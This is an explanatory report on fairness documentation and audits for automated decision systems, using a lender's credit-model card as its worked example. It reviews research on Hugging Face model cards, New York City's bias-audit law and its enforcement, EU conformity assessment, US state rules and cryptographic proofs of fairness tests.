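| People | 1,000 in group A and 200 in group B, as applicants reported it; another 100 of unknown group |
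| Unit of analysis | One model decision per person, before any staff override. Leaves out 40 people in group B who failed the earlier selfie check; with them, the ratio would be 0.65 |
| Threshold | Approve at a repayment score of 67% or more, where a loan breaks even (a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $200) |
| Criterion | Equal selection rates, with a minimum impact ratio of 0.80 that the lender set before the test. Reason: refusal is the main harm, and the lender can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid |
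| Result | **Fail.** Approved 620 of 1,000 in A (62%) and 96 of 200 in B (48%). Impact ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.90 |
| Unknown group | Approved 50 of 100. Depending on which groups they belong to, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.99, before allowing for chance |
| Other criteria | Precision 87% in A and 75% in B, now that all 716 loans to people of known group have ended. True and false positive rates unknown |
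| Remedies rejected | Refusing 20 more people in A: ratio 0.80, but no benefit to B. Separate thresholds: ruled out on legal advice. Reweighing: ratio 0.78 on fresh records, with more defaults |
| Decision | The chief risk officer granted a waiver until December 31, 2026, because the previous model's ratio was 0.70 |
| Void if | The model version, threshold or loan product changes; the self-employed share of group B's applicants leaves the range of 40% to 60%; the waiver expires |
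| Date and names | June 1, 2026; the engineer who ran the test and the reviewer |

The lender's critics can now recalculate the ratio from the counts, argue that the 40 people who failed the selfie check should be included, or ask for evidence about the previous model. An engineer who raises the threshold next year will see that the result no longer applies.

The interval also makes it harder for the lender to present a ratio of 0.82 next quarter as proof of improvement.

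### What developers write in practice

Most research on documentation uses Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The site displays each model's README file as its model card, so a card can be anything from a full report to a single line.

The largest early study of model cards was *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). In October 2022, Hugging Face had 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in 74% of the cards, but a section on limitations in only 17% and on evaluation in 15%. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Evaluation sections tended to give results for a whole test set, which can't reveal a gap between groups.

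Datasets had even less documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets had a card with anything in it in July 2022.

Coverage doesn't seem to have improved as the site grew. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), more than 60% of models had no card and fewer than 15% reported their accuracy.

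Studies of the cards' contents found little about fairness. For *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people read the cards of 500 popular models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. The cards for 96% of the models contained nothing about bias, risks and limitations. The paper also reports that about 88% of developers overstated their model's performance. The overstatement need not be dishonest, since models often score lower on new data than on their developers' own test sets, but it is a good reason to rerun a test before relying on a card.

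Popular models tend to have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined the cards of 18 popular models and found that 17 had sample code to help people run the model, but only 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse that could warn them when not to use it.

The fields that matter most for a fairness check are often empty, even in detailed model cards. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) sorted the contents of 48 detailed cards, selected from popular models, into the sections that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. The field for decision thresholds was empty in 45 cards, and the field for results by combinations of traits was empty in 44. Some of these models generate text or images and may have no threshold to report, but a text generator can still work less well for some groups than for others.

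*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset creators documented a dataset's uses best and its collection and processing worst. Readers need the collection and processing sections to find out who is missing from the data and how it was labeled.

All of these studies cover public models and datasets. A bank's internal files may be more thorough, since bank examiners can ask to see them, but outsiders can rarely check.

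### Whether documentation changes what people do

Some evidence suggests that prompts change what builders write. In a small experiment, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) tested DocML, a tool that builds the model card inside the notebook where engineers write code. Participants without the tool wrote mostly about performance, while those with it took a broader view of what to document. The tool also kept the card consistent with the notebook. Without it, participants either left material out of the card or copied it across by hand.

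To measure the effect on readers, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, spent about 40 minutes writing each card. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 2.2% in the first batch of 26 models, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. They rose by 29% in the second batch of 16, with no significant change in the comparison models.

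The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But they added the second batch a week later, and the three weeks after that also included Thanksgiving. The evidence that cards increase downloads is therefore weak. Downloads are also a poor measure of a fairness entry's success, because a fairness entry should sometimes lead people not to use a model.

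Interactive cards may work better than static ones. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and others in which interactive cards helped people understand how a model behaves. None of these experiments tested whether a card stopped anyone from using a model on the wrong people.

### Records that software writes

Much of the lender's good entry consists of numbers that its pipeline already calculates. Copying them by hand takes time and introduces errors, so the lender could automate that part:

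1. When training starts, software records the versions of the data and code. It also calculates a hash of the data, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file.
2. The fairness test adds a hash of the model to the log of its results.
3. A template copies the figures from that log into a new version of the card and leaves blanks for a person to fill in.
4. The release gate blocks the model if a required field is blank or if the hash on the card belongs to another model.
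5. A named reviewer signs the card, and the pipeline archives it without overwriting the previous version.

The archive matters because a model can change a lot between versions. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so results for either version would mislead someone using the other.

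Software can also produce an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, licence and base model. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated these lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*. Every list had all the required fields and would have passed an automatic check for them, but information on limitations and responsible use was sparse or missing.

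Some tools add a digital signature that reveals any later change to the record. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, which creates a signed record during training that includes hashes of the files. This helps to establish which data the lender used, but not whether the labels in the data were right.

Language models can write whole model cards. Toma and colleagues removed the cards of their 48 models and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the remaining files and any research papers. A panel of language models found no errors in 26 of the new cards and one faulty section in most of the others. Most of the errors were mismatches with the source, such as a wrong dataset size. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was also on the panel, and the researchers didn't check the panel's findings by hand, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

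In the new cards, the threshold field was empty for 33 models, down from 45, which suggests that some developers had the information but hadn't put it in the card. Results for combinations of traits were still missing for 41 models, compared with 44 before, and no program can find these results in the files if nobody ran the tests.

Other fields depend on human decisions. Software can't work out why the lender chose equal selection rates, whether repayment is a good measure of creditworthiness, or how large a gap is acceptable. A language model may fill in such fields anyway. When Toma and colleagues told one to reorganise the original cards without adding anything, it invented material about intended users in 15 of the 48, often by adding groups such as businesses and educators, and about ethical considerations in 15. On the lender's card, it might recommend the model for mortgages, a use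 nobody has tested.

Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets for a different reason. They want dataset creators to think about each question, which creators need not do if a program fills in the answers. The lender can reasonably automate the counts and hashes but require a person to write the reasons.

### Appearance and accountability

Critics argue that these documents let a company look responsible without making it answerable to anyone. The company writes its own card, chooses the metric and decides what to leave out. The people a model affects may never see the card or understand it. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and recommended outside audits as well.

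The criticism is strongest against vague entries. A dated, specific statement lets others hold the company to it. If the lender's card gives a ratio of 0.77 for a named model and period, an auditor can rerun the test. A bank that buys the model can put the figure in the contract and demand compensation if it is false. Amsterdam's claim about its welfare-fraud model, for example, was definite enough for journalists to compare with the pilot results.

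However, they could do so only because they had obtained the results. A specific claim is no easier to verify than a vague one if the company does not share the records.

Companies also often have a reason to be vague when documentation is voluntary. In the United States, a lender that records a ratio of 0.77 may create evidence against itself, whereas "tested for bias; passed" gives a claimant very little to use. The EU's rules reduce this problem for high-risk systems by requiring signed test reports and the metrics behind them, although providers still have much freedom to choose those metrics.

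The technical documentation that the EU requires is for authorities and independent assessors, and the provider doesn't have to publish it. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request access through the market surveillance authority, which should respond without undue delay under the EU's 2026 amendments. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for national equality bodies, covers this documentation in its chapter on those bodies' powers. An applicant who suspects discrimination would probably need one of these public bodies to take up the case before anyone compared the lender's documentation with its decisions.

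## What audits and certificates attest

When a lender fills in its own model card, regulators and customers often want independent evidence as well. This can come from an audit, an assessment against a standard or a mathematical proof. Each supports a different claim, so a company that calls its model "certified" should also state what the certificate covers.

| Attestation | What the assessor examines | Assessor | Requirement | What a pass leaves open |
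|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City bias audit | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | An independent auditor | Calculate the figures, which the employer then publishes | Whether the figures are acceptable |
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's procedures for AI | A certification body | The standard's rules on procedures | How large the gap is in any particular model |
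| EU internal control | Procedures, technical documentation and design process | The company that provides the system | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Whether an outsider would agree |
| EU outside assessment | Procedures and technical documentation | A notified body, which is an assessor approved under EU law | The same rules | How large a gap is acceptable |
| Cryptographic proof | One calculation with one model and one dataset | Anyone with the checking software | A stated result or limit | Whether the data resembles the people the model will judge |

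An audit can examine only a limited number of cases at a particular time, so it can't guarantee how a system will treat everyone.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated employment decision tools, which score or sort candidates for hiring or promotion. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

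New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule another conclusion. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited within the past year.

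Guidance from the New York City department that enforces the law sets out what an audit must contain (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratio compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

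An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, women's interview rate is a third of men's.

The employer must publish the rates and ratios, the number of people in each group and the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data, and the dates of the audit and of the tool's first use. The law sets no pass mark and, according to the department, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". If our lender's counts came from a hiring tool, the employer would publish an impact ratio of 0.77 and could keep using the tool unless an anti-discrimination law prevented it.

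The auditor normally uses records of real candidates, which can come from several employers and different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on this pooled data if it contributed some of its own or is using the tool for the first time. It could publish an audit of 100,000 candidates even if only 200 of them had applied to that employer. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. The auditor is not allowed to infer race from surnames and addresses, so the ratios exclude people who didn't give their race.

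The department has no list of approved auditors. An auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's vendor or have a significant financial interest in either, and can't have helped to develop, use or distribute the tool. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, and the team published its data and code. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Some employers had also replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

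The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one position or set of positions. They came from 31 organisations and 11 known auditors, and covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
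| Date of the tool's first use not found, although the law requires it | 86% |
| Job not identified | 62% |
| Auditor not named | 3.4% |

A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the law divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate also didn't match the counts printed beside it.

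The first row may be compatible with an earlier result that Gerchick and colleagues cite from *Null Compliance*, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and 14 combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 61% of full audits would have at least one ratio below 0.8. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance in small groups, and the law doesn't require the confidence intervals that would help identify them.

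The low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

**Test data** appeared in 16% of the reports, and it was unclear what data another 9% used. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores have no systematic link to race or sex, so the resulting ratios provide no information about the tool. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

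**Missing group data** makes many of the other ratios uncertain. Several audits lacked race or sex data for more than half of applicants. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the unknown applicants to each group in turn. They calculated that group's ratio as if the tool had rejected all of these applicants and again as if it had selected them all, keeping the other groups' rates fixed.

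For our lender, which has 100 applicants of unknown group, this method puts group B's ratio between 0.52 and 1.05. The range narrows to between 0.60 and 0.99 if the lender also discloses that it approved 50 of the 100. New York's law doesn't require employers to publish that figure, and Gerchick and colleagues think such laws should require it.

In the audits that gave the number of applicants whose group was unknown, 70% of the ratios could be below the four-fifths threshold (0.8) in the extreme case. They can't all be that low at once, because the same unknown applicants can't belong to every group. Assuming instead that the unknown applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones lowers the figure to 28%. Both percentages measure how often an audit fails to rule out a ratio below the threshold, not how many tools discriminate.

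Pooling data across employers also makes it unclear whose applicants the auditor counted. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, since the law allows employers to share data, but a job seeker reading one of these reports can't tell how that employer's own applicants fared.

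Employers must renew their audits every year, but the team could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 to a report from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool. Several of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

Some companies still drew sweeping conclusions. One audit based entirely on test data displayed every result in green, for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where it lacked group data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

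Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. Three concern access to the results: a central public archive, a ban on overwriting old audits, and a standard machine-readable format. Five concern the analysis. Auditors should cover more traits, such as age and disability, get better access to the system, calculate the possible effect of missing data, test the thresholds employers actually use, and follow published rules when they declare a result. The last two would require employers to disclose who reviewed the audit and what action followed, and to register an audit before using a tool, with visible penalties for those that don't. They concede that many of the recommendations would be hard to implement and that all ten together would probably not be enough.

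### Employers that published nothing

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 New York employers about five months after enforcement began. They found that 18 employers (5%) had posted audit reports and 13 (3%) had posted notices telling applicants about a tool.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it or sent notices by email. An employer that gives other factors at least as much weight as the tool's output can also decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an outsider can't tell which has judged its position correctly. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

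Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit may give a claimant evidence for one. Employers with poor results therefore have more reason than others to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published ratios may be better than those of hiring tools in general.

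The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. Enforcement depended on complaints, and the department received very few. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

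The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to the Comptroller, the department hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers not to take the quiet so far as a sign of low risk. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

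### Certifying a process

New York's auditors calculate numbers about a tool, whereas most certificates based on standards cover an organisation's procedures. The best known of these standards is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It requires an organisation to have a system for managing AI that includes a policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a way to correct faults. An outside certification body can check that the system exists and that staff follow it.

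IEEE 7003, from an international engineers' association, deals more directly with fairness. It describes how a team should look for unwanted bias throughout a system's life, which includes considering who might be affected, whether the data represents them and how their situation might change. The team records its reasoning in a "bias profile". Neither standard sets a maximum permitted gap for all models.

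Two lenders could therefore hold the same certificate and treat applicants very differently. Suppose both require a senior manager's approval for any model with an impact ratio below a set limit, but one sets the limit at 0.80 and the other at 0.60. Our lender, with a ratio of 0.77 and a signed waiver, would comply with its own rule as fully as a lender with a ratio of 0.95.

A process certificate still covers what one measurement can't, such as whether anyone would notice if the ratio fell next year and who would have to act. A customer that buys a new model version every month may care more about this than about a test of last year's version. The certificate may cover only some of a company's products or offices, so its scope is also worth checking.

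If a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU commissioned and listed in its Official Journal, EU law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. Most of these standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. Standards on bias management and dataset quality are among those still in development.

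A provider that follows the October standard can show that its quality management is in order, but it must show separately that its data and testing meet the law's requirements.

### Who assesses a system in the EU

"Conformity assessment" is the AI Act's term for checking that a high-risk system meets its requirements. The word suggests an outside inspector, but most of the uses discussed so far don't need one. The European Commission's *Article 43*, from its online edition of the Act, sets out who does the checking:

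| System | Assessor |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometric systems on the high-risk list, if the provider applied harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| The same biometric systems without those standards | A notified body |
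| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

If our lender had built its credit model in the EU, it would assess the model without an outside assessor. The lender's selfie check wouldn't need one either, because the EU AI Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes software that only confirms a person's claimed identity.

The self-assessment has three steps, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system also meets them, and verifies that its design process and monitoring of the system match the documentation. *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment*, a guide for companies, stresses that none of the necessary evidence can be produced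 during the assessment, so a provider that never tested its model by group would discover the omission too late.

When a notified body assesses a system and finds that it conforms, the body issues a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7*, the certificate identifies the provider and the system, gives the conclusions of the examination and lists any conditions. Like the self-assessment, it is based on requirements that set no maximum gap between groups, so it can't by itself show that a gap is small.

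A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system keeps learning after its release and the provider planned and documented the changes in advance. The Commission can also require outside assessment for the uses that providers now assess themselves, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

None of this is compulsory yet. The European Union postponed the rules because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. The 2026 amendments also clarify that a manufacturer doesn't have to hire an outside assessor just because its product contains high-risk AI, if the law on that product doesn't require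 one. Assessors already approved under product laws have until January 28, 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

### Audit duties in the United States

Federal agencies have moved away from judging employers and lenders by unequal results. In April 2025 an executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for them. The CFPB changes and the Justice Department's opinion on the EEOC guidelines, both described earlier, went further in 2026.

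Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026) reports that New York wrote disparate-impact liability into its human rights law and that New Jersey adopted a similar rule in December 2025. Under New York's amendment, a practice with a discriminatory effect must be job-related and serve a business need that no less discriminatory practice could meet. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* connects the amendment to New York City's audits under Local Law 144. The city law lets an employer publish a low impact ratio and do nothing about it, but an applicant could use that ratio as evidence under state law.

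States that regulate AI in hiring have mostly avoided compulsory audits:

| Place | Main duties for employers | Outside audit? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Publish an annual bias audit and notify candidates | Yes | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California | Keep records of automated decisions for four years | No, but testing for bias counts as evidence in a discrimination case | October 1, 2025 |
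| Illinois | Avoid AI with a discriminatory effect, don't use ZIP codes as a proxy, and notify employees | No | January 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Tell applicants and employees about the tool, its purpose and its data | No, but courts may consider testing for bias | October 1, 2027 |

The legal details keep changing. In June 2026, Illinois postponed its rules on how to notify employees, so employers must notify them without official instructions. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it in 2025 before its duties applied.

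Unlike New York City, California and Connecticut encourage employers to test their tools by letting them use the tests, and their response to the results, as evidence in their defence. But employers don't have to publish anything, so applicants may learn of a disparity only after they sue.

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, may show what happens in such cases. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected each time. He sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let much of the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Workday denies the allegations,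 and neither ruling decided whether its software discriminates.

The case shows two gaps in New York City's Local Law 144. The law puts its duties on employers, although the vendor usually has the model and much of the data. It also covers only race and sex, so even a flawless audit would provide no evidence on an age claim.

### Cryptographic proofs

An outside auditor usually needs to see the model or the data, and companies often refuse because the model is a trade secret or the records are private. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof offers a way around this by letting one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it.

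Our lender could use one like this:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its model, which is a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. If the lender later changed the model, the code would no longer match.
2. An independent tester draws a new sample of applicants and commits to those records too.
3. Software applies the model to the sample, counts the approvals in each group, and produces a proof that it did so correctly.
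4. A regulator checks the proof. It learns, for example, that the model approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B, but sees neither the model nor any applicant's record.

A valid proof makes it practically impossible for the lender to report a false result for that model and sample, so others do not need to trust whoever did the calculation. The lender could also attach a proof to every live decision to show that the tested model made that decision, although producing proofs for a large model takes far more computing than running the model.

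The proof covers only the calculation. If the repayment records are wrong, or the tester has put people in the wrong groups, the calculated error rate can be wrong even though the proof is valid. The proof also doesn't cover the final lending decision, because a loan officer can still overrule the model.

The order of the first two steps matters because the tester needs fresh records that the lender couldn't have used to build or choose its model, as with the statistical guarantees described earlier. The sample must also be large enough, because a proof shows that the arithmetic is correct but doesn't reduce sampling error.

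### Whether audits should be mandatory

Critics can point to New York, where few employers published anything, some of those that did used meaningless data, and nobody has shown that the law reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

A weak audit can also do harm if people believe it. An applicant who sees passing results on a dashboard may trust a tool that nobody has tested on real people. Auditors depend on the companies that hire them, and those companies may prefer auditors who usually report good results. The duty to audit applies only to employers that use software. No law requires an employer to publish the selection rates of its human recruiters, so an applicant who avoids an audited tool may face a more biased person.

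Cost is the other main objection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes in the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time. EU lawmakers accept that the missing standards made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. A small company may have to pay for lawyers and assessors before it knows what the final standards will require.

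The argument for a mandate is that companies have little reason to publish bad results voluntarily, so the public mostly sees good ones. Local Law 144 made 116 audits public, more than half of which had at least one ratio below 0.8. Publication also allowed researchers to find the random test data and the missing applicants. The pymetrics study described earlier, by contrast, needed access to a vendor's data that few outsiders ever get.

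Many of New York's failures also come from choices that lawmakers could change. They could define the tools covered by what the software does, rather than by how much weight an employer says it gives a score. They could require audits to use data on each employer's own applicants and collect the results in one archive. Financial audits had similar problems with independence and comparability, and governments responded with licences and common rules. These changes would cost employers more, which strengthens the case for limiting the audit requirement to decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring and credit.

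Whether to set a pass mark is a harder choice. If there is none, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and change nothing, but a company that has to meet one may do whatever raises its ratio, as our lender could by refusing 20 more people in group A. Lawmakers could instead require any company with a low ratio to explain it publicly, report which alternatives it tested and let the regulator check the answer. The regulator would need the staff and technical knowledge to do this, and the Comptroller found that New York City's department had not been using such resources.
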